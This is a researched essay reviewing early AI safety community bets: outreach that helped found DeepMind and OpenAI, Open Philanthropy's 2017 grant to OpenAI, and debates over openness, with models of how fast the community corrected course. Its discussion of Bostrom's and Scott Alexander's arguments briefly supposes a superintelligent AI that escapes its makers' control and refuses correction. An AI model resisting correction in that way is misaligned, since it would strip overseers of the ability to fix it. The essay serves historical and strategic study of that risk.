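# Early AI Safety Bets Judged in Retrospect: When Doubts Arose and How Fast the Community Changed Course

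## What it means for a safety bet to backfire, and how to date its correction

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and with the rationalist forums, especially the website LessWrong. It was tiny for most of its history. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), an essay on effective altruism's main discussion site, the EA Forum, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning.

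Much of the later argument has been about three of the community's early choices. Between about 2000 and 2015, its members warned technology founders and investors about advanced AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism that became Coefficient Giving in 2025, began a $30 million grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. From 2017, safety researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Each choice was a bet, because people committed money, work or reputation expecting that AI risk would fall. Some of those involved now think the bets raised the risk. Others defend them, and some people doubt that they changed much.

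### The aim behind the bets

The bets shared an aim called differential progress. *Differential progress* (EA Forum, 2022) defines it as speeding up progress that lowers risk and delaying progress that raises it. The idea generalises a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered as an alternative to slowing all technology down. In AI, it became the hope of advancing alignment (making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) faster than capabilities (what the systems can do).

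Suppose that capabilities will reach a dangerous level in 20 years and that a working alignment method will take 25. A project that saves two years of alignment work but brings dangerous AI one year closer cuts the gap from five years to four. If it instead saves one year of alignment work and brings dangerous AI two years closer, the gap grows to six. Nobody has good measurements of either effect for any real project, which leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* (2022) complained that because most of the ways a piece of research might help alignment lie in the future, a researcher can reach any conclusion about the work, and will want to conclude that it is good.

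This aim did not guide everyone to the same degree. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that it had little influence on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest groups. Ngo says it became more influential as effective altruist thinking spread, which justified research more directly by its consequences. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and criticizes the field's record, including Ngo's own part in it.

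### Sign, and how it flips

The sign of a bet is whether it reduced risk overall (positive) or increased it (negative), regardless of how much. A bet backfires when people expect a positive sign and get a negative one. Bostrom (2014) uses the term similarly in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford, where the sign of something is whether one wants more or less of it. He guessed that the world should want slower progress in computer hardware, somewhat slower progress in AI and faster progress on controlling AI, but found the sign of economic growth very hard to tell.

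Bostrom's talk was mainly about what happens when a sign turns out to be wrong. In his example, a hiker with a map and compass is working out the exact heading and how much water to pour away, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may be pointing anywhere, which makes these careful adjustments useless. Bostrom calls a discovery like this a crucial consideration, one that would "overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct effort.

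Such considerations can come in a series, each reversing the one before. Bostrom's example was whether to fund nanotechnology. The first reason to fund it is that it could bring medical advances and clean energy, but it could also produce terrible weapons. The next argument is that someone will develop it anyway, so responsible people should get there first. But they are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. Against that, nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, which is a reason to start one now. Bostrom continued the series further and saw no reason to think that it had reached its end. He remarked that the same template could apply to other technologies. He was writing more than a year before OpenAI existed, but with AI in place of nanotechnology, the template contains a good part of the later quarrel over OpenAI.

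Bostrom had no clear remedy, but his suggestions included avoiding hasty, irrevocable actions and changing one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to demand, because another argument may follow. Discounting new arguments in this way should have tempered enthusiasm for the bets, and it should also temper the conviction that they were mistakes.

### Compared with what?

Risk can rise after a bet for unrelated reasons, so judging whether the bet backfired requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had nobody made it. Readers raised this point in replies to *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), the opening post of Ngo's series. One asked what the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress would have been with no public attempt at alignment research. Another suspected that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, in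 which case it is unclear whether anyone had a better option.

A counterfactual also has to be something the people involved could have done. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a longer reply to Ngo, considers several candidates, including a joint commitment by the leading AI companies to stop at an agreed level of capability. Its author doubts that the community was strong enough to bring these about. If winning a dispute inside a company takes the support of half the staff and only 5% are safety-minded, that 5% will not win it by holding leaders to account.

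Ngo is wary of counterfactual arguments because the past could have gone so many ways that a motivated person can nearly always find one in which their own work helped. This seems a good reason to distrust people's counterfactuals about themselves, but no one can judge whether a bet helped or hurt without using some counterfactual. Counterfactuals also have a separate limit. If two groups would each have built the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, so by a strict counterfactual test neither caused harm. That may be right about each group's effect and still be a poor way to assign responsibility.

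### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

Retrospectives often confuse whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time with whether it turned out harmful. The psychologist Ward Edwards called any decision made under uncertainty a bet, whose quality "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", a principle that people easily accept but find hard to apply.

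Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a set of medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. They had the same information as the physician in both versions, so the outcome should have made no difference. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher on average after a success.

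The original experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who had said outcomes should not count. A related error, hindsight bias, makes an outcome look more foreseeable than it was.

Outcomes do have legitimate uses. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that results can improve estimates of the odds in later, similar decisions. A fair amount of the original reasoning behind the AI bets survives in papers, grant write-ups and emails, so there is less need to infer it from the results. Improving later decisions is probably the better reason to look at them.

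Unlike the bypass patient's outcome, the outcome of these bets is not yet known. The harm at issue is a change in the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. People can observe a proxy, usually whether powerful AI came sooner, but they need a separate argument that sooner means more dangerous. Ngo does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Ngo's criticism is of conduct, that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. This argument avoids having to estimate the total harm, but it still depends on showing that they did bring about the opposite, which again requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

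### Five dates

A reassessment is a stated change or review of opinion about whether a bet's net effect is good or bad. A correction is a change of conduct that follows from a reassessment, such as ending funding, leaving an organisation or giving different advice. People who admit doubts but carry on as before have reassessed without correcting. A change that happens without any reassessment, as when a grant runs out, is not a correction.

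This kind of dating has a precedent in the study of environmental and health hazards. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects specialists' histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The agency asked each specialist when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it and when, what costs and benefits followed, and what lessons might help later decisions. For asbestos, the warning came in 1898 from Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998.

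For the AI bets, there are five dates to look for:

- commitment, when people hand over the money, take the job or publish the method;
- first public objection, the earliest datable statement by anyone that the bet may raise risk (private doubts are hard to date, and memory is generous about them);
- acknowledgement, when people who made the bet say that its sign may have been negative;
- change of conduct;
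- end of the effect, when the bet no longer alters the level of risk.

A correction lag is the time from the commitment to one of the later dates, and the choice of date matters a good deal. A community full of critics may object within days but take years to act. Some of the dates may also be missing. People who still stand by their bet will not have acknowledged a mistake, which is evidence of stubbornness only if the bet was in fact bad.

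A bet's effects may never end. When Britain decided on its ban, epidemiologists expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years from exposures that had already happened. The European Environment Agency wrote of "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences. AI bets may be worse in this respect, because asbestos fibres do not multiply in the lung, whereas other researchers can copy a published training method, improve it and build products on it. A funder that stops paying does not close the company, which keeps its staff and other investors.

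The asbestos comparison is also biased, because all 14 histories in the collection concern hazards that people wrongly thought harmless. The European Environment Agency looked for cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none it considered suitable. So the collection cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. The three AI bets have a similar problem, since they attract attention largely because people have come to doubt them.

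### A simple model of lag

Suppose a bet does 1 unit of harm in its first year, and the yearly harm doubles each year after that. Over *n* years it does 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 units of harm, which is 1 unit after one year, 7 after three and 31 after five. More than half of the total always falls in the last year before the bet is stopped, so stopping a year earlier would have prevented most of the harm.

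The arithmetic assumes that the bet makes things worse than they would have been without it, that the harm can be measured on one scale and doubles every year, and that it stops as soon as conduct changes. Other assumptions give very different results.

| What the bet does | Total if stopped after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Stopping at year 1 instead of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
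| Harm starts at 1 and doubles yearly | 1 | 7 | 31 | avoids 97% of the harm |
| Harm is constant at 1 a year | 1 | 3 | 5 | avoids 80% |
| 20 units of harm at the outset, then 1 a year | 21 | 23 | 25 | avoids 16% |
| Benefit starts at 1 and doubles yearly | 1 (benefit) | 7 (benefit) | 31 (benefit) | loses 97% of the benefit |

Researchers disagree about whether anything like doubling applies to AI. Ngo argues that progress compounds, because work done earlier lets people do more later. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, has argued nearly the opposite about language models, writing that "increased LM investment now will significantly slow down progress later". He is concerned about overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in capabilities. If early work uses up the easy gains, slower progress later offsets some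 of the early harm, and a long lag might do little harm overall. Ngo answers that safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up one input to AI after another, leaving hardly any bottleneck to slow later progress. Neither offers a measured growth rate, and the doubling here is only a convenient choice.

Founding a company or publishing a method may do most of its harm at the outset. In that case, quick correction prevents very little of the harm, and nearly everything depends on how careful people are before they commit.

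If the bet was good, "correcting" it is a mistake, and doing so sooner causes more harm. This could be true of support for Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. One reply to Ngo's opening post predicted that many readers would think Anthropic's existence is good for the world. Its defenders value having a developer at the frontier that worries about losing control of AI. If they are right, a supporter who withdrew at the first objection would have made things worse.

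The model can also include doubt about whether the bet helps or harms. Let *p* be the probability that the bet is harmful, and suppose the possible harm and benefit are equal in size and double yearly. Continuing from the end of year one to the end of year five then has an expected harm of 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 30(2*p* − 1) units. At *p* = 0.6 that is 6 units, although the actual harm or benefit would be 30, and at *p* = 0.5 it is zero. Now suppose that one more year would reveal for certain whether the bet is harmful, and that stopping is final. Waiting that year does 2 units of harm if the bet is bad and preserves 30 units of benefit if it is good, so it is better than stopping at once unless *p* is above about 0.94.

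That is a strong argument for patience, but it rests on generous assumptions. The stakes are unequal when a bet might contribute to human extinction, another year of evidence may settle nothing, and stopping is not always final. On 7 September 1854 the physician John Snow recommended removing the handle of a London water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera. The authorities took it off the next day, 30 years before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the microbe responsible. Had Snow been wrong, some residents would have been angry and inconvenienced, but the handle could have been put back. A funder can sometimes pause a grant and resume it later, which makes mistakenly acting on an early objection much less harmful than in the model.

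## 2000 to 2015: warnings about advanced AI reach founders and investors

From about 2000, a handful of people tried to persuade rich or technically gifted listeners that machines might surpass human intelligence and that this could end in catastrophe. This was the earliest of the three bets, and it consisted mostly of introductions and ideas, which can't be taken back once shared, whereas a funder can pause a grant. The effort cost little money, and its effects are harder to trace than those of a grant or a published method.

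### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009, according to TIME (2023). The institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first aimed to bring about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky only later turned to the theory of making such a machine safe. According to one longtime forum member, the institute still planned around 2013 for a small team to build a self-improving AI with good goals, though other readers doubt that this describes its strategy fairly. Its message to early audiences was roughly that it mattered enormously who built such a machine and how, not that nobody should ever build one.

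The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference where researchers and futurists met wealthy people. Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, was one of its backers.

Shane Legg belonged to this circle before DeepMind existed. The institute gave him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, and in 2008 he finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. With the researcher Ben Goertzel, he popularized the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for an AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. According to a fuller version of *Shane Legg*, such talk then put people on the "lunatic fringe". He discussed the risk to human survival in a LessWrong interview in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind to build AGI. He had understood the warning before most people heard it, so his decision to start the company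 is hard to explain as a failure to grasp the risk.

The company was DeepMind, which Legg started in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer. Hassabis told venture capitalists that DeepMind would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. People were "quite confused", he recalled at a Stanford event that McDowell (2026) reported. The founders needed investors who already took the idea seriously. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

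According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), Hassabis then went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house, planning to win him over by talking about chess. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14. Thiel and his venture firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time), and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

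The community as a whole seems to have contributed more to DeepMind's start than Yudkowsky did personally. Thiel told Mallaby that Yudkowsky's endorsement had counted for a lot, because he had known Yudkowsky for about six years and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and would probably have reached him by some other route without Yudkowsky's introduction. Mallaby also gives Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner, more credit than Thiel for the decision to invest. Hassabis could not easily have replaced the Summit and the small set of investors around it who, in 2010, did not find AGI ridiculous.

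Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later a major funder of safety work, invested in DeepMind through his investment fund. The fund joined the second and third rounds (series B and C) but not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Forum histories sometimes list Tallinn among DeepMind's original backers, an error he has corrected.

### Musk hears the warning

Hassabis soon began to pass the warning on. In about 2012 he met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund organized, and the two later had lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if civilization collapsed on Earth. Hassabis replied that Musk should add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in TIME, Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right and invested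 $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

A few weeks later Musk, who had invested in DeepMind to keep watch over it, described the company to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. A LessWrong essay on Mallaby's book, also titled *Book review*, suggests that Musk's boasting about his stake may have helped prompt Google to buy DeepMind. Musk tried to buy it himself in early 2014 but lost to Google. Facebook had offered the founders more money but would not accept their conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Google accepted both and paid $650 million. Musk came to fear Google's control of AI more than any other company's.

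In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a lead that no rival could overcome, and that a machine with badly chosen goals would then be impossible to stop. He wanted developers to cooperate and to build such a system only for everyone's benefit. The book became a bestseller, with praise from Bill Gates on its cover. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He was already worried, because Hassabis had alarmed him about two years earlier, but the book may have increased his concern. Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, praised the book in a blog post in February 2015.

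In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant, about $1 million, to the institute the same year. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, had known the arguments since 2007 but had discounted them, partly because Yudkowsky's group had no impressive endorsements. He changed his mind after prominent people, including some AI researchers, took Bostrom's book seriously. It was therefore reasonable in early 2015 to think that the outreach was working. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI later that year.

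### How a warning becomes a business plan

The people doing the outreach wanted money and talent for safety research, and they wanted whoever built advanced AI to take the danger seriously. They had to convince listeners that AGI was possible, perhaps within decades, that it would be the most powerful technology ever made, and that nobody knew how to control it. A listener could accept the first two claims but dismiss the third, and would then have a strong reason to start or fund an AI company.

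Thiel is an extreme example of a backer who stayed interested in technology but came to despise caution about it. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said in a September 2025 lecture that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

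Musk responded differently, in a way that may be more dangerous because it grew out of real fear. He accepted that AI could destroy humanity and concluded that he should be among those building it. Another Fortune (2023) article reports that when he explained the launch of xAI, his second AI company, in July 2023, he said that one could be "a spectator or a participant" and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. Metz and colleagues write that the DeepMind founders had similarly believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from the risks of AI because they understood those risks. Each new founder can believe this about himself and doubt it about the others, so each careful laboratory gives someone else a reason to found another.

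Outreach to founders also has a selection problem. Suppose a speaker convinces 20 wealthy people that AGI is coming, and each has a 5% chance of responding by starting a company to build it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The others may become more careful, and some may fund research, but that does not cancel the new company. These numbers are invented, and real listeners influence one another, but the asymmetry is plausible. One reader of Ngo's retrospective argued that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it, and that AI founders either never accepted the danger or hoped to win the race and use their influence well.

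This is worse with an audience of entrepreneurs, who got rich by starting companies. Ngo contrasts this kind of outreach with Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which had no prestige and, in Ngo's view, recruited far more people who could think clearly about alignment.

### Why the founders started OpenAI

Court cases and OpenAI's own disclosures have made many of the founders' messages public, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Bostrom's nanotechnology example had included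 the same step.

A month later Altman sent details. The new group would aim to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern it: Musk, Altman, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy. Altman also suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all". In November, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the group released any technology that might endanger humanity. The plans clearly used the vocabulary of the warnings, and perhaps reflected some of their substance, but Altman put starting the laboratory ahead of a public call for regulation.

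The emails also contradict a popular story about OpenAI's origin. Metz and colleagues write that Musk and Page quarrelled at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, where Page looked forward to digital minds competing with people and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. In their account, the two soon stopped speaking, and a few weeks later Musk had the dinner with Altman that led to OpenAI. Fortune (2023), following Isaacson, places the quarrel at a birthday celebration in 2013, and there may have been more than one argument. If the decisive one took place in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan, so the quarrel could have hardened his resolve but could not have given him the idea.

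DeepMind's oversight board met for the first time on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX, with Musk present. The meeting angered Hassabis. Mallaby writes that Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor who later joined OpenAI's board, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. By the time of the meeting, Musk had already been discussing a rival to DeepMind for almost three months.

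Musk's messages are mostly about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, said Musk was concerned that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In April 2016 Musk wrote that it was wise to be cautious and to distribute the power of AI widely rather than leave it under the control of one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." His lawsuit against the company went to trial in 2026 and failed because he had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) also traced OpenAI's mission to the founders' shared worry about any single person or for-profit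 company controlling AI.

They worried about who would own AI, while Yudkowsky worried that nobody could control it. The two worries are easy to confuse because Bostrom's argument about an unbeatable lead supports both. Someone who fears that the winner will rule the world has a reason to enter the race, but if nobody can control the AI, a second entrant only makes things worse.

It is hard to know how much of this the founders believed. People around Musk knew that he feared Google's control of DeepMind, so Altman's email to him is at least as good evidence of what Altman thought would persuade him as of what Altman believed. Ngo once attributed OpenAI's founding to Silicon Valley's habit of rushing into action, but now finds that explanation far too charitable and attributes the founding to a desire for power. Musk had also just lost a bidding war. He eventually gave OpenAI $38 million,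 nearly four times his gift for safety research after Puerto Rico, and in late 2017 he tried to take control of it. Still, the warnings had some lasting effect. In 2018 Brockman urged Musk to put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet, interpreted it as Altman firing back after a hostile exchange two months before. Even if the tweet was a taunt, several independent accounts support the claim about DeepMind. The claim about OpenAI has less support. In the published emails from 2015 in which Altman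 and Musk planned the company, the stated reason for starting it is Google, and Yudkowsky is not mentioned. He probably influenced that decision mainly through DeepMind, which he had helped to get its first funding and which OpenAI's founders set out to beat.

### What might have happened without the warnings

Large companies were becoming interested in AI for their own reasons. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students published a neural network that recognized objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton held an auction instead. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid, though DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Of the four bidders, only DeepMind is known to have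 benefited from ties to Yudkowsky's circle. The auction helped convince Hassabis that DeepMind could not stay independent.

On this view, several firms would have competed to build powerful AI regardless of what anyone said at a Singularity Summit. Their founders would have claimed good motives, because people generally do. Musk might have needed a different pitch, and the rival to Google might have appeared a few years later or under someone else. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor doubted for this kind of reason that OpenAI had much net effect on cooperation between AI developers.

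This argument is stronger for the years after 2012 than for 2010, when most investors did not understand what Hassabis was offering. It is also stronger on whether a race would happen than on when it would start. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. The LessWrong *Book review* questions this because, in much of Mallaby's own evidence, Altman and Musk start the race for reasons particular to them. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful project, and OpenAI ended that hope. It was already fragile, because it required every other rich and ambitious person to stay out and Google to keep its promises to DeepMind.

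Defenders of the outreach can also point to Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's entry into the field, which both followed from it. Safety researchers found jobs inside the leading laboratories, where they could work on the most advanced systems. Legg signed the 2023 public statement that named AI as an extinction risk, and politicians find such a warning harder to dismiss when it comes from the people building the technology. One forum commenter thought it a clear win that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, because ten years earlier the commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or an ordinary technology company with no interest in the danger.

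Some of these benefits are smaller than they look. OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have found work at DeepMind, so OpenAI does not deserve credit for everything they did. The oversight board that DeepMind's founders won from Google was the most concrete safeguard to result from the early warnings, but the Substack *Book Review* calls that plan a complete failure. The board no longer exists, and Google now sells military technology to the government.

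There is fairly strong evidence that the outreach helped DeepMind start when it did and shaped who founded OpenAI and its stated purpose. The evidence that it made powerful AI arrive much sooner is weak. The safety community had no obvious influence on Hinton's work, which every later laboratory drew on, or on the bidding for it.

### When suspicion arose, and what changed

Yudkowsky has said in an interview that he did his crying in 2015, which a forum reader took to mean after OpenAI's founding. He was recalling a private feeling later, so the remark dates his despair only roughly, and it doesn't show whether he blamed the outreach. In public he blamed the founders, writing in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and outweighed everything else those involved had done with their lives. Some forum commenters say he went much further and admitted that his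 main achievement was to help both companies into existence and make things worse by his own standards. One who thought he had said something like this remembered it only vaguely.

Others were slower to worry. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) presented the creation of OpenAI as a sign of progress, even though the website of his Future of Life Institute had carried a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open*. In 2021 Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, discussed an argument by the scientist Michael Nielsen on the podcast of the careers group 80,000 Hours. Nielsen had argued that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI might have been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with it much. This was a public objection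 to the outreach itself, eleven years after Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Earlier critics had objected to what OpenAI's founders did with the outreach.

The discussion that year also showed that having influential allies made it awkward to criticize them. Some readers thought Yudkowsky's attack on Musk and OpenAI was itself harmful, because safety advocates needed the cooperation of both. A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* wanted the subject kept out of public forums.

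Yudkowsky did change his own approach. On 1 April 2022 he announced that his institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at about zero. TIME treated the announcement as serious despite its date. A year later, thirteen years after the DeepMind introduction, he wrote an article for the magazine, addressed to the public and to governments, calling for a halt to further training runs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed such a demand had no popular support until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were more receptive. It is doubtful that this counts as a correction, because the reason he gave was new information about public opinion, not regret about having courted investors. He did add that he had seen hardly any "galaxy brained ideas", meaning overly clever schemes, succeed over the previous 22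 years.

Much of the wider community kept trying to win over powerful sceptics but changed which ones it approached. Ngo describes three waves of this effort, aimed at Silicon Valley, then academic machine learning, then the US government. Ngo does not much blame Yudkowsky's institute for the first wave, because evidence that prestigious allies may be bad allies takes time to accumulate. Ngo is harsher on those who kept courting prestige after 2015, when that evidence was available.

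## 2015 to 2021: OpenAI's launch and the $30 million grant

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Altman, Thiel and others. Open Philanthropy, which was not one of these founding donors, granted it $30 million fifteen months later, in March 2017, when OpenAI already had staff, research and plenty of critics. In later arguments, people often conflate the launch with the grant, as if effective altruists had paid for OpenAI's creation.

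### Objections to the launch

The founders promised to spread AI widely so that no single company could control it. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs, mostly in decent hands, could contain the occasional bad actor.

Doubts about OpenAI appeared within four days of its launch. In *What Will It Take to Build Virtuous AI?* (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would get to define a good outcome for all, and said that things could still go wrong without a financial incentive. Two days later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?*, apparently the first prominent argument that OpenAI would increase the risk it meant to reduce.

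Alexander thought the founders feared the wrong kind of developer. Anyone who could get a superintelligent AI to do evil would at least be in control of it, and he didn't expect anybody to manage that. He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on untested. Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon a superintelligent AI is switched on.

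Alexander's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in something like a month. As evidence, he noted that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Giving everyone an AI does not help in a hard takeoff, because there is hardly any time between the first useful system and the point where nobody controls any of them. The second assumption is that control is difficult. Google Maps still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff after years of refinement by Google's engineers, and an AI smarter than its makers might not accept a patch.

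Alexander conceded that the founders' plan makes more sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy. But he didn't think it would achieve much in that case, since governments already break up companies that grow too powerful. So far AI has improved over years, not in a single month, which is closer to the founders' picture, but that doesn't settle what happens once systems are well beyond human ability.

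Other critics made the same comparison with nuclear weapons. *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (2015), published on 26 December, said that a killer AI became a worry only when OpenAI planned to give the technology to everybody. On the other side, Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by arguing for public scrutiny and against secret, large-scale AI projects. Hibbard also expected the scale of computing resources to matter for the first human-level AI. If only a few organizations can afford the machines, a careless individual who downloads the technology is much less of a threat.

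The safety community had no agreed position. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted disagreement both inside and outside the community, and thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term effects complex.

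OpenAI's founders privately accepted much of Alexander's point within weeks. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the others that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that as AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open", according to the email reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. By March 2017 OpenAI was also saying publicly that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons.

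That was a fast response to the objection about openness, though Sutskever's email suggests that some of the founders had never meant the openness to last. It also didn't address a larger worry about competition. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was heating up, and OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation" by people who needed a risky strategy to keep up. His biggest hope was that the founders knew something he didn't. His second was that they had made a simple mistake, because "these people don't let errors go uncorrected for long".

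### The grant of March 2017

Open Philanthropy knew Alexander's argument and listed his essay as one of three sources for *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its public explanation of the grant. It had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks of AI at the launch, and thought that distributing AI broadly might either reduce or increase them. After OpenAI's later statements, it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

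OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed a grant of $10 million a year for three years. The grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and Open Philanthropy received no equity. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

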